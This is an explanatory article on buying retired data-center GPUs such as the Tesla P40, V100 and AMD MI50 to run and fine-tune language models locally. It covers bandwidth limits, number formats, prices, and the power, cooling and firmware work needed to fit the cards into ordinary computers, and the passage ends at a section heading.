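# Running and fine-tuning AI models on retired data-center GPUs: hobbyists, university labs and small firms

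## What retired data-center cards are and what local AI needs from them

A retired data-center card is a graphics processor (GPU) that a cloud company or another large operator bought for its servers, used for some years and then sold in working order. Since 2023 hobbyists, university labs and small firms have bought such cards to run language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on their own premises. This is usually called local AI, meaning that the model runs on hardware the user controls rather than through a company's online service. It is affordable because server hardware loses value quickly. Nvidia's Tesla V100 cost about $10,000 when it came out in 2017. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes building a 128-GPU machine entirely from second-hand parts, reports that by March 2026 the 16 GB version sold for $50 or $60 when bought in bulk as a bare server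 module.

### What a GPU does for a language model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, plus a recipe for combining them with text. Mistral 7B, a well-known model with 7.2 billion parameters, is small by current standards. It is open-weight, meaning its developer lets anyone download the parameters and run them. The computer handles text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word letter is roughly 1,000 tokens. The model writes one token at a time, adding each to the text before computing the next. Every token takes billions of multiplications and additions, most of them independent of one another, so a GPU can do thousands at once.

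A model's parameters need to be in the card's own memory, or VRAM, for the GPU to reach them quickly. In the usual format each parameter takes 16 bits (two bytes), so a seven-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB and only just fits on a 16 GB card. Any parameters that don't fit stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which slows the model down badly. The common solution is quantization, which stores the parameters in fewer bits, often four, but loses some accuracy. At four bits, the same model takes 3.5 GB (real files are slightly larger), and a 24 GB card has room for a 30-billion-parameter model. VRAM also has to hold the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. With long texts, the cache can become larger than the parameters, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

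Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends on which of two phases it is in. In prompt processing, the model can read all the input tokens together, so the GPU fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for many tokens. The chip's arithmetic speed therefore limits this phase. A 1,000-token prompt to a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 14 trillion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. A V100, with a rated peak of 125 trillion operations a second, could in theory finish that in about a ninth of a second.

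Generation, in which the model writes its answer, demands more of the memory. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the parameters again and uses each one only once. Speed therefore depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the GPU can read from its VRAM. The V100 reads 900 GB per second. Dividing that by 14 GB gives a ceiling of 64 tokens a second for the seven-billion-parameter model. The ceiling for the four-bit version is about 257, so quantization can increase speed as well as save space.

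The roofline model covers both cases with one formula. Arithmetic throughput cannot exceed $\min(P,\ B \cdot I)$, where *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, *B* is its memory bandwidth and *I* is the number of operations per byte read. Generating text for a single user with 16-bit parameters takes about one operation per byte. Keeping a V100's arithmetic units busy would take about 139 (125 trillion operations per second divided by 900 billion bytes per second), so they are idle more than 99% of the time during single-user generation.

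This is why old server cards have aged better than their arithmetic speed would suggest. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, the H100, Nvidia's data-center card of 2022, has eight times the arithmetic speed of a V100 but less than four times its bandwidth. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) shows that generation takes most of the time when inputs are short, but prompt processing overtakes it beyond a certain length. Someone who chats with a model in short messages will therefore mostly notice the difference in bandwidth, while someone who feeds in long documents will notice the difference in arithmetic speed. Tyson's *AI enthusiast adds Nvidia Tesla V100 as loud as a lawnmower* (2026) describes a gaming PC whose owner added a V100 for $266 and ran a 27-billion-parameter model at 32 tokens a second, which is about 24 words a second and much faster than anyone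 reads.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, needs much more memory. Adjusting every parameter takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter by a common rule of thumb, because the training program has to store corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. The seven-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 GB to fine-tune, compared with 14 GB to run. Some methods train only a small set of added parameters, and without them fine-tuning on a single old card would mostly be impossible.

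### How the cards reach their buyers

Data centers retire large numbers of GPUs that still work. Newer cards do more computing with the same floor space and electricity, so an operator short of both benefits from replacing old cards before they fail. Cao and colleagues report that data centers usually keep a GPU for about three years, in line with its warranty, and that Nvidia shipped more than three million GPUs to data centers in 2023.

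Three years is probably too short as a general rule, though. Microsoft periodically retires the hardware behind older types of rented machine on Azure, its cloud service, starting with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 GPUs. As Microsoft's *Migrate your ND series virtual machines by September 6, 2023* announced, the P40 machines closed seven years after the card came out. The V100 machines lasted until 30 September 2025, and Microsoft let a few regions keep them until June 2026. Microsoft may have bought some of those cards late, but the design was eight or nine years old by then.

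The biggest lots go through brokers. One of them, Compute Exchange, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026 and has had requests ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Its customers are cloud providers, startups and other companies. Individuals buy from dismantlers, who take servers apart and sell the cards singly or in small batches on eBay or the Chinese platforms Taobao and Alibaba. A university computing center that upgrades can hand its old servers down to a department or a single lab, so those cards may never reach the market.

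In October 2026, the IT vendor Core 4 Solutions listed an entire cluster on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Its 300 racks held 9,600 A100s, the generation of Nvidia card after the V100. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), reported that each rack had four computing nodes with eight 40 GB cards per node. It valued the A100s alone at about $24 million, or $2,500 each. Hobbyists won't buy 300 racks, but if a dismantler bought the cluster and broke it up, the 9,600 cards could be sold individually. All of them are server modules, which need an adapter to work in an ordinary computer.

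### Open weights, llama.cpp and the P40

Hobbyists had little use for cheap server cards until there were good models to run on them. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers, and within days the parameters leaked online. In March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA in four-bit form on an ordinary laptop.

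The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA started the same month. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) gathered 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum, dating up to January 2025, and read a sample closely. They found that its members build on half-finished work. When one member released a fine-tuned model, WizardVicunaLM, but lacked the means to train larger versions, others donated computing time to train versions of up to 30 billion parameters, then shared them in quantized form.

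People running and fine-tuning AI models on retired cards needed VRAM more than anything else, and the Tesla P40 had 24 GB. At its lowest it sold for about $100, according to Hardware Corner's *NVIDIA's Blackwell Shakeup* (2025), a fraction of the price of the RTX 3090, a gaming card with the same amount of memory. Azure shut down its P40 machines in the year the forum started, which may have added to the supply. Although the card has no fan and buyers had to rig up their own cooling, demand had pushed the price up to between $350 and $450 by March 2025. The price of the V100 module fell instead, from $215 in May 2024 to $50 or $60 two years later. Cao and colleagues attribute that fall to oversupply. They expect prices to rise again if many people follow their example, and the P40's history suggests they are right.

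Five older cards come up again and again in builders' plans:

- The Nvidia P40 (2016) has 24 GB of fairly slow memory, and Nvidia designed it for running models that were already trained.
- The Nvidia P100, also from 2016, has at most 16 GB, but of a much faster kind, and its main market was scientific computing.
- The Nvidia V100 (2017) comes with 16 or 32 GB and was the first Nvidia card with tensor cores, circuits specially for the matrix multiplications that neural networks consist of.
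- The AMD Instinct MI50 (2018) has 16 or 32 GB and slightly more bandwidth than a V100, with a much thinner supply of software.
- The AMD Instinct MI60 is the MI50's larger sibling, with 32 GB and a little more of the same chip switched on.

### Who buys them, and why

Hobbyists want to learn without paying for each use. One forum member in the study by Lee and colleagues calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, while the cheapest online provider would have charged $400. The saving depends on the machine and how heavily it is used. Another member estimated that a new Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices, which is a good argument for buying old hardware.

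Used cards shorten that wait considerably. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second on Qwen 3.6* (Downing, 2026) describes a complete machine that cost $1,042. For some builders, working on the hardware is the hobby. *Wrangling Datacenter GPUs Into A Desktop* (Cockfield, 2026) describes one who made a circuit board to carry two V100s. Control also matters to this group. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained that online models changed without notice and broke their work, and many disliked the providers' content filters and preferred to set their own limits.

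University labs and research groups have many users, little money and results they do not want to leak. *MITRA* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about a physics collaboration's internal documents. The assistant runs the four-bit version of Mistral 7B on the collaboration's own servers, with GPUs such as Nvidia's T4, a small server card with about 15 GB of usable memory. The collaboration runs the model itself mainly to keep unpublished analyses on its own network, but also because paying an online provider for every question from thousands of members would have been expensive.

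For small firms the motive is usually confidentiality. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs* describes a lawyer who runs an open-weight model in the office so that case files don't have to leave it. The lawyer estimates that 50% to 60% of the practice's AI work can now be done without the leading commercial models. The rest presumably still goes to them, so a firm that runs its own cards may remain a cloud customer.

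Privacy is the motive all three groups share, but running a model locally only partly protects it. Prompts don't go to an online provider, but *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) points out that the software around the model can still keep them in memory, save them to disk or expose them through a network connection. Internet surveys have also found local model servers that anyone could reach.

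Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to models can check who their customers are, watch for misuse and refuse service. This oversight is one of the main ways to notice or stop harmful uses of AI, but it doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own V100.

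## Choosing a card: memory, bandwidth, number formats and price

A buyer should start from the model the machine has to run, because a low price doesn't make up for a card having too little memory to hold it. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 27 billion parameters takes about 15 GB in four-bit form. A 16 GB card is too small in practice, since the key-value cache also needs memory. That leaves the P40, the MI60 and the 32 GB versions of the V100 and MI50, which the buyer can compare on bandwidth, arithmetic speed and price.

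The V100 comes as either a card for PCIe, the ordinary expansion slot on a motherboard, or a bare module for a server socket called SXM2. The module needs an adapter to fit a PCIe slot. It is about 10% faster at arithmetic and can draw up to 300 watts, compared with 250 for the PCIe card. Both come with either 16 or 32 GB of memory.

The speeds in the table are peak figures in trillions of operations a second. The P40 figures come from NVIDIA's *Tesla P40 GPU Accelerator* (2016) and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P40 & Tesla P4*, the P100 figures from an NVIDIA data sheet, the V100 figures from Tübingen ML Cloud's *V100* (2026), and the AMD figures from the GFX906 Wiki, a community reference on the chip in the MI50 and MI60. The table also includes two gaming cards for comparison. The bandwidth of the RTX 3090, now mostly bought second-hand, comes from Jan's *Benchmarking NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM*,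 and that of the RTX 5060 Ti, sold new, comes from *$200 Modded Tesla V100 for Local AI in 2026* (2026).

| Card | Design launched | VRAM | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 16-bit speed | 32-bit speed | Power (W) | Latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P40 | 2016 | 24 GB | 347 | 0.19 | 12 | 250 | $260–330 (June 2026) |
| P100 (PCIe) | 2016 | 16 GB | 732 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 250 | $170 (May 2026) |
| V100 16 GB (module) | 2017 | 16 GB | 900 | 125 | 15.7 | 300 | $200–270 with adapter (June 2026) |
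| V100 32 GB (PCIe) | 2017 | 32 GB | 900 | 112 | 14 | 250 | $700–900 (autumn 2026) |
| MI50 16 GB | 2018 | 16 GB | 1,024 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 300 | $100 (December 2025) |
| MI50 32 GB | 2018 | 32 GB | 1,024 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 300 | €380–450 (December 2025) |
| MI60 | 2018 | 32 GB | 1,024 | 29.5 | 14.8 | 300 | $300 (late 2024) |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 24 GB | 936 | 71 | 35.6 | 350 | $700–1,730 (spring 2026) |
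| RTX 5060 Ti | 2025 | 16 GB | 448 | 47 | 24 | 180 | $499–589 (June 2026) |

For the V100 and the two RTX cards, the 16-bit figure is the speed of the tensor cores. Without them, the V100's figure would be about 31, according to Griswold Labs' *Adding V100 GPUs to an Unraid Server for LLM Inference* (2026). The P40's figure of 0.19 is correct.

### The ceiling on generation speed

The GPU reads the parameters again for every token, so a single user can get at most $B/S$ tokens a second, where *B* is the card's memory bandwidth in gigabytes per second and *S* is the gigabytes it reads per token.

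For a dense model, *S* is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The simplest four-bit format in llama.cpp groups parameters into blocks of 32 and adds a 16-bit scaling factor to each block, so each parameter takes an average of 4.5 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model therefore takes 27 × 4.5 / 8, or about 15.2 GB. Dividing each card's bandwidth by that size gives a ceiling of 23 tokens a second on a P40, 59 on a V100 and 67 on an MI50. By this measure, the V100 nearly matches the RTX 3090, a gaming card released three years later, which has a ceiling of 62.

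Real speeds are lower, sometimes by more than half. In *AMD Radeon Instinct MI50-32GB*, the blogger wtarreau (2025) measured about 25 tokens a second on an MI50 with a dense 32-billion-parameter model. The file was 18.7 GB, so the ceiling was 55 tokens a second. Part of the gap arises because the memory falls short of its rated bandwidth. The fastest reads the GFX906 Wiki measured on this chip were about 870 GB/s, 85% of the rated figure. The GPU also has to unpack the four-bit numbers before it can multiply them. In wtarreau's tests, a more elaborate four-bit format made the file only 6% larger but cut speed by about a fifth, to 20 tokens a second.

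Each token also involves a fixed delay. A model is a stack of layers, and for each layer the GPU starts several small programs in turn, with a short pause at each start. am17an's *Optimizing Token Generation in llama.cpp's CUDA Backend* describes speeding up generation by merging some of these steps and running others side by side. The delay matters most for small models, because the GPU takes little time to read them from memory. Tom's Hardware's *$200 'socketed' Nvidia AI GPU for servers hacked into a PCIe card* compared a V100 with an RTX 3060, a gaming card with 360 GB/s of bandwidth, on a small Google model. The V100 has two and a half times the bandwidth but was only 42% faster, at 108 tokens a second against 76.

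Long texts slow generation further, because the GPU reads the key-value cache along with the parameters. Lon.TV's *The Cheapest 32GB Nvidia GPU You Can Buy for Local AI* reports 45 tokens a second from a dense 27-billion-parameter model on a 32 GB V100. If the model was a four-bit version, that speed is three quarters of the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. The speed dropped to between 24 and 30 tokens a second when a context window of more than 96,000 tokens was about 80% full.

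Based on these few measurements, a buyer can expect a dense model to reach roughly 40% to 75% of the ceiling. For the P40, that would mean 9 to 17 tokens a second with the 27-billion-parameter model, probably nearer the top of the range because fixed overhead matters less on a card with slow memory. That is only slightly faster than most people read.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so *S* shrinks while the VRAM it needs stays the same. On wtarreau's MI50, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about three billion per token generated 76 tokens a second, three times as many as the dense model of similar size. The formula would allow more than 450, but with so little data to read, fixed overhead takes up most of the time. VRAM therefore matters more than the last 100 GB/s of bandwidth for a buyer who mainly wants to run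 such models. Even a 16 GB V100 can be enough, since alelec's *datacentre under the desk* (2026) reports 55 to 100 tokens a second from mixture-of-experts models with 26 and 35 billion parameters. The larger model can't fit in 16 GB at four bits per parameter, so it must have used fewer bits or kept some parameters in ordinary memory.

The other technique is multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield more than one token. The owner of the gaming PC with the very loud V100, tymscar, splits a 19 GB model evenly between that card and an RTX 4080 with 736 GB/s. The two cards take turns, so at one token per reading their memory bandwidth limits the machine to about 43 tokens a second, and it reaches 32. With multi-token prediction, tymscar expects 50 to 60 on predictable text such as program code.

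### Number formats

GPUs do arithmetic in several number formats, and a chip that is fast in one can be very slow in another. The three that matter most here are float32, float16 and bfloat16. A float32 number has eight bits for its exponent, which sets how large or small it can be, and 23 bits for its digits. Float16, the older 16-bit format, has five exponent bits and ten for the digits, and cannot hold anything above 65,504. Bfloat16, the newer one, has eight exponent bits and seven for the digits, so it covers the same range as float32 but less precisely. Many developers now release models in bfloat16, but none of the five old designs has circuits for it.

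The P40 has the worst number-format problem because it is very slow at 16-bit arithmetic. Each of its processor blocks completes 128 32-bit operations per clock cycle but only two 16-bit ones. In *Half-precision throughput on compute 6.1*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a programmer asked whether the "2" in the manual was an error for 256. The reply said that the figure was correct and that the card supports 16-bit arithmetic only so that programs written for other cards will run. The P40 performs 0.19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 1/64 of its 32-bit rate. The 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 billion operations for each token, so a program that calculated in 16 bits would generate at most 3.5 tokens a second, whatever the bandwidth.

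Programs get around the P40's slow 16-bit arithmetic by storing numbers in few bits and converting them to 32 bits for the calculation. The P40 can also multiply and add 8-bit integers quickly, at 47 trillion operations a second according to NVIDIA. llama.cpp uses these integer instructions for quantized models, which is a large part of why the card became popular with llama.cpp users. Software that relies on fast 16-bit arithmetic will run very slowly on the P40.

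Unlike the P40, the P100 runs float16 at twice its 32-bit rate, but NVIDIA lists the 8-bit instructions only for the P40 and smaller related cards.

The V100's tensor cores multiply float16 matrices and add up the results in 32 bits. Support for bfloat16 came two generations later, with Ampere, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The RTX 3090 is an Ampere card and supports it, but software on a V100 has to convert a bfloat16 model to another format. Converting to float16 usually works, but any value above 65,504 overflows to infinity and can ruin the output. Converting to 32 bits is safe but doubles the memory needed and leaves the tensor cores idle. These limits rarely matter for running quantized models in llama.cpp, but they do matter for training.

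AMD's MI50 ties with the MI60 for the highest bandwidth in the table, but it has no matrix units, and its 16-bit speed is about a fifth of the V100 module's. It has instructions for 4-bit and 8-bit integers, and the GFX906 Wiki measured about 86 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so quantized models are slowed less than the table suggests. The slowdown is mainly in prompt processing. In wtarreau's comparison on a seven-billion-parameter model, the MI50 generated text at 68% of the speed of an RTX 3090 but processed the prompt at only 23%. With the 32-billion-parameter model, it processed at most 278 prompt tokens a second, so a 10,000-token document would take over half a minute before the answer began.

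A V100 ought to be several times faster at reading prompts, but the home builds don't show that speedup. With a 27-billion-parameter model, tymscar's two cards read only 133 to 160 tokens a second. Short test prompts or software that makes poor use of the tensor cores may explain the low speed. For anyone buying a V100 to get through long documents, a measurement with the same model and program is a much better guide than the data sheet's 125 trillion operations a second.

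### What the cards cost

Before 2022 the P40 was a niche item at $100 to $150, according to GPUDojo's *What the AI Boom Did to Used GPU Prices*. By late 2024 the blogger Pat had seen it rise from $150 to nearly $400 "almost overnight", and it was still at about that price in March 2025. *Building a personal, private AI computer on a budget* records a purchase of two cards for €660. Prices have since fallen somewhat. GPUDojo's *NVIDIA Tesla P40* tracked the cheapest listings at $269 to $368 between March and May 2026, and Local AI Master (2026) puts most used cards at $260 to $330 with shipping in June.

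The 16 GB V100 is cheap because it usually comes as a bare module. Cao and colleagues reported a price of $50 or $60 in March 2026, but that was for bulk purchases. In the Tom's Hardware test, a single module cost about $100 and the adapter another $100, while tymscar paid £150 for the module and £50 for the adapter. By November, Amir was recommending a complete small computer with a 16 GB V100 for $699 (*You can grab an AI mini PC housing an Nvidia Tesla GPU*, 2026).

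The 32 GB module costs $500, five times as much as the 16 GB one, according to Tom's Hardware. As a PCIe card, the 32 GB version cost about $1,300 in March 2025, according to Hardware Corner, and $700 to $719 in September 2026, according to TWiT.tv's *Affordable AI* (2026). *NVIDIA Tesla V100 de 2017 volta com força na IA* (Rockweew, 2026) reports, based on a single post on X, that the price rose by about $200 in October, which would make it roughly $900. Some buyers pay less. *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s to a Lenovo mini* (Downing, 2026) describes a machine from November that cost $875 per card, including all the other parts. The lawyer with the office server paid about $2,400 for each board of four V100s, or $600 per GPU, according to Tom's Hardware.

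AMD's cards are the hardest to price. A 32 GB MI50 cost around $250 when wtarreau bought one in late 2025. By the time wtarreau wanted another, most sellers were asking €380 to €450, and a few were asking €1,700. Pat saw an MI60 for $300 in late 2024, but that price is probably well out of date.

These markets are so small that a popular video or blog post can cause the cards to sell out. The shortage of new memory chips also keeps prices high, and Amir uses it to explain the sudden appeal of a GPU from 2017. Rockweew's article says that the price of 32 GB V100s rose even though a large batch had just reached the market. A quoted price is therefore reliable for a few weeks at most.

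The P40 costs about $12 per gigabyte of VRAM, the 16 GB V100 with its adapter $13 to $17, and the 32 GB PCIe V100 $22 to $28. Some older cards cost just over $3 per gigabyte, but GPUDojo's *Tesla P40* warns against the K80, whose 24 GB is split evenly between two GPUs, and calls the 24 GB M40 slow.

### Old cards against new ones

The RTX 5060 Ti costs about twice as much as a 16 GB V100 with its adapter and has half the memory bandwidth. But it uses 180 watts instead of 300 and comes with a warranty, a video output, a fan and years of software updates, which Nvidia and AMD have stopped or are stopping for the old cards. It is worth the higher price for someone who needs no more than 16 GB and would rather not build anything.

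The price gap is wider at 32 GB. Lon.TV, which earns a commission on V100 sales, bought one for about half the $1,300 price of a new Intel card with the same memory. The Intel card was much better at other work, making a five-second video clip in under a minute and a half, compared with three and a half minutes on the V100. One recent video model was too slow to use on the V100.

The old cards also compare well with whole computers. In Downing's comparison, a $5,399 Mac Studio was slightly faster than the $1,042 machine with three V100s on short texts, but the V100s were faster from about 64,000 tokens. The lawyer's server has since grown to 12 cards. Its owner says it generates a single answer faster than linked DGX Sparks, Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, do in published results, at half the price of three of them (Downing, 2026, *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia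 V100s*). Both comparisons come from people who built the V100 machine themselves and had good reason to tune it well.

Used gaming cards also compete with retired data-center GPUs. GPUDojo listed the RTX 3090 at $700 in May 2026, while HomelabPicks (2026) gave $1,730 in March and said its figures came from completed sales. The higher price is more believable, since wtarreau had already estimated about €5,000 for three. Workshops also sell the RTX 2080 Ti with its memory expanded to 22 GB, for $499 according to TweakTown.

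### For and against the MI50

wtarreau's case for the MI50 is simple. Two cards cost €500 with shipping and provide 64 GB, when the nearest equivalent in RTX 3090s would have cost ten times as much. They can hold a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, squeezed to under two bits per parameter, and write 20 tokens a second with it. One job with a very long text took a minute, compared with 20 hours on the server processor that wtarreau had used before.

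Pat nearly bought an MI50 but decided against it. Pat first rented a Radeon Pro VII, a workstation card with the same chip and memory as the 16 GB MI50, and ran the nine-billion-parameter model that Pat already used for editing blog posts. The model generated 7.6 tokens a second on the rented card and 14.8 on Pat's own gaming card, an RX 6700 XT with about a third of the bandwidth.

Something was probably wrong with the setup that produced 7.6 tokens a second. At five bits the model takes between 6 and 7 GB, so the bandwidth formula gives a ceiling of around 150 tokens a second on the rented card, and 7.6 is 5% of that. wtarreau got three times the speed from a model more than three times as large. Pat also suspected the setup, having read reports of about 40 tokens a second from other owners.

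Pat had already run AI software on an AMD card, checked that the GPU was busy and tried other settings, but still couldn't find the fault. A buyer without that experience could spend many evenings troubleshooting. Pat also said that some AI programs won't run on AMD hardware at all, and that online services did the same small jobs faster for pennies a month. About a year later, Pat was slightly more positive about using cheap 16 and 32 GB server cards for background tasks such as reading receipts. The MI50 is therefore a good buy for someone who runs Linux, uses llama.cpp and enjoys troubleshooting. It was a bargain at $250, but at €450 its price is close enough to that of a 32 GB V100 module that most people would do better to pay the difference for Nvidia's software.

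### Three budgets

For a buyer with about $300, the best card depends on the size of the model. A 16 GB V100 with an adapter is the fastest choice for models that fit in 14 GB, which include dense models of up to about 20 billion parameters and some larger mixture-of-experts models. For a dense model of 27 to 32 billion parameters, the P40 is the only Nvidia card in the table at this price with enough memory, but it is slow. The P100 suits people who want to spend $170 and avoid the adapter.

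For $600 to $1,000, the best choice is a single 32 GB V100. The PCIe version is easier to install and worth up to about $800. If it costs more, the $500 module with an adapter works as well for less money. Two 16 GB modules with adapters would cost about $400 and provide the same total memory, but the model has to be split between them. A buyer who also wants to make images or video is better off getting the RTX 5060 Ti or saving for a new 32 GB card.

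Around $3,500 buys four 32 GB V100s (128 GB of VRAM in all) and a computer to run them. This setup suits large mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read little of it per token. For fine-tuning in bfloat16, or for software that expects a recent GPU, one or two RTX 3090s are a better buy, despite having far less memory. Renting the same type of card for an hour is worthwhile before spending that much, and Pat's test of the Radeon Pro VII cost three cents.

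## Fitting a server card into an ordinary computer

Nvidia and AMD designed these cards for servers, which have different power plugs, strong fans at the front of the case and firmware set up for large GPUs. In an ordinary computer, the buyer has to make up for all three differences. It helps to deal with them in order, because the driver can fail to find the card whether the card lacks power or the firmware can't handle it.

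### Power

The P40 fits a normal PCIe slot, but its power socket takes the eight-pin plug that usually powers a processor. The PCIe versions of the P100 and V100 use the same plug. A graphics card's eight-pin plug looks similar but has its 12-volt and ground wires reversed, so forcing it in can cause a short circuit. Many power supplies have only one processor plug, which the motherboard needs. Nvidia's adapter cable solves this by joining two graphics plugs into one processor plug.

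The builder of the P40 machine in *An old GPU put to use for new LLMs* replaced the power supply with another of the same brand to get an extra processor plug, but reused some of the old cables. The detachable cables of modular power supplies can be wired differently from one model to the next, even when the plugs fit. Switching the computer on destroyed two hard drives. The builder then switched to the right cables, this time checking the pins with a multimeter first, and everything worked.

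If the power supply is too weak, a card may work until it gets busy and then fail. *V100MAXXING*, a guide to building with V100 modules, describes a training job on four of them, powered by a single 1,200-watt supply, during which one card stopped responding. The whole machine could in theory draw about 1,500 watts. It also tripped a 15-amp household breaker on a hot day, with each GPU limited to 150 watts and two idle computers on the same circuit. A faulty supply can also look like a software problem. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server* reports that a bad supply caused crashes in the lawyer's office server.

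### Cooling

None of the five cards has a fan, because a server's own fans push air through the heatsinks. *An old GPU put to use for new LLMs* reports that a P40 without added airflow climbed to about 95°C over ten minutes and then shut down.

An overheating card first lowers its clock speed, which is known as throttling. The model usually starts at normal speed and slows down after several minutes. The slowdown is easy to miss in a chat, because generating text leaves most of the card's arithmetic units idle anyway. It should show up sooner when the model processes a long document. Nvidia's command-line monitor, `nvidia-smi`, shows the temperature and clock speed, and can show why a card has slowed down.

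Most builders 3D-print a duct and attach a fan to the end of the card. The P40 builder used a blower, a type of fan that pushes air hard through a narrow opening, and the card ran at 38°C when idle and about 65°C while generating text. The card and blower barely fitted in the case, so it helps to measure the case before buying. A photo in Downing's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (2026) shows that each of the three V100s in the $1,042 machine also has a printed duct and blower.

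The fan's speed also has to follow the card's temperature. A motherboard normally sets fan speeds by the processor's temperature, and the processor may be cool while the GPU is overheating. The P40 builder wrote a small Linux service that reads the GPU's temperature and adjusts the blower to match, after which the blower was barely audible. This requires a fan with a four-pin plug. A fan wired straight to the power supply always runs at full speed.

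Fans can be very loud at full speed. The fan on the adapter in the £200 gaming-PC build measured 82 decibels on a smartwatch, just under the 85 at which workplace guidance commonly recommends hearing protection. A used rack server doesn't need the ducts, but it is also noisy. One owner keeps four P40s in a rack server in an unheated building in Minnesota. In winter, the server's firmware treats freezing temperatures as a sensor fault and runs every fan at full speed, and the owner can hear it from the house 150 feet away.

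Fresh thermal paste can help cool a card this old. On the forum Lemmy, a home-server owner called pech reports 24°C at idle after replacing the paste on a P40 with liquid metal. Liquid metal conducts electricity and can ruin the card if it spills, so ordinary paste is safer. The cheapest measure is a lower power limit, which takes one command and slows the card only a little, as the $200 build below shows.

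### Firmware and the missing display

The computer's firmware, or BIOS, gives each PCIe device a window in the processor's memory address range. As van de Meer explains in *BIOS erklärt, Teil 9* (2026), these windows used to lie below the 4 GB mark, a limit left over from 32-bit computers. On van de Meer's server board, all the cards share just under 1.7 GB of that space. A 32 GB V100 needs a 32 GB window, and so does the 24 GB P40, because window sizes go up in powers of two.

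The "Above 4G Decoding" setting lifts the limit. Without it, the computer may not start with the card installed, or it may start and list the card while the driver reports that the card has no usable memory region. On some boards the option appears only after the user turns off the older "legacy" startup mode. Some desktop boards don't have the setting, so buyers who already own the computer should check for it before ordering a card.

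Turning the setting on isn't always enough, because the firmware may still reserve too little address space above 4 GB. Server boards often let the owner change the amount, but small office computers generally don't, which is why the Lenovo build stopped at two cards.

The cards also have no video output. The monitor has to plug into the motherboard, which works only if the processor has built-in graphics, or into a second graphics card. Many owners do without a monitor and control the machine over the network. Remote access is best set up before installing Nvidia's driver, since *V100MAXXING* reports sometimes getting a blank screen afterwards. Someone who wants a V100 with a fan and video outputs can buy the workstation version, the Quadro GV100, which a reader of Tom's Hardware priced at $1,200 and up.

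On Windows, Nvidia's driver starts a V100 in a compute-only mode, which doesn't work with WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows that much AI software expects. Running Linux instead avoids the problem. A reader commenting under Cockfield's article says Windows users can also switch the card to the ordinary display mode, though that mode is slower.

### SXM2 adapters and NVLink boards

An SXM2 module lies flat on a server board and screws down like a large processor. It already communicates over PCIe, so an adapter mainly has to connect the socket to the slot and supply power. Most adapters take two ordinary graphics-card power plugs, which makes them easier to power than a P40.

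Adapters have become much cheaper. *V100MAXXING* records eBay prices falling from $1,000 to $500 and then $300, and one seller who would make a board for $150. The adapter in the $200 build cost about $100. Many adapters are bare boards, so buyers should check whether the price includes a heatsink and a fan. Commenters on Hackaday's *Getting A Proprietary-Bus GPU Onto PCIe Enables Cheaper Local LLMs, For Now* also found modules on eBay with the adapter already attached, which the listings didn't always mention. *V100MAXXING* warns that cheap SXM2 A100s, apparently from self-driving cars, may not work in a server board and may even ruin it.

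A single-card adapter can't use NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs. NVLink on a V100 module carries up to 300 GB/s, counting both directions, compared with about 32 GB/s for a full PCIe slot of the same age. Using NVLink requires a board with several SXM2 sockets. pech bought a Chinese board for two V100s on eBay and called it "surprisingly plug and play". The YouTuber Jun Yamog put four 32 GB modules on a carrier board, with modified A100 heatsinks to remove 300 watts of heat from each chip, and got about 100 tokens a second on short prompts, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Négy Tesla V100 GPU-ból épült AI-erőmű* (2026).

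Another way to get a four-card NVLink board is to buy a server that contains one. *V100MAXXING* recommends two Gigabyte models, at about $985 and $1,200 without processors, memory, GPUs or a power supply. These servers draw 12-volt power from their rack, so the build in *V100MAXXING* uses two used HP server power supplies, at $20 each, connected through $15 boards made for cryptocurrency miners. This is a cheap way to get four linked cards, but a wiring mistake could destroy all of them.

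Whether NVLink is worth the trouble depends on how the software divides the model. *Caveman repurposes old mining rig for local AI* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model spread over mismatched cards, where a single-lane PCIe link, a sixteenth of a full slot, was only 10% busy. But a Tom's Hardware reader using the mining version of the V100, which has a restricted PCIe link, found two cards acceptable and three very slow. *V100MAXXING* reports active NVLink connections but no recorded traffic during training. For one or two cards running a model for a single user, the plain adapter is the sensible choice.

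### The $200 V100

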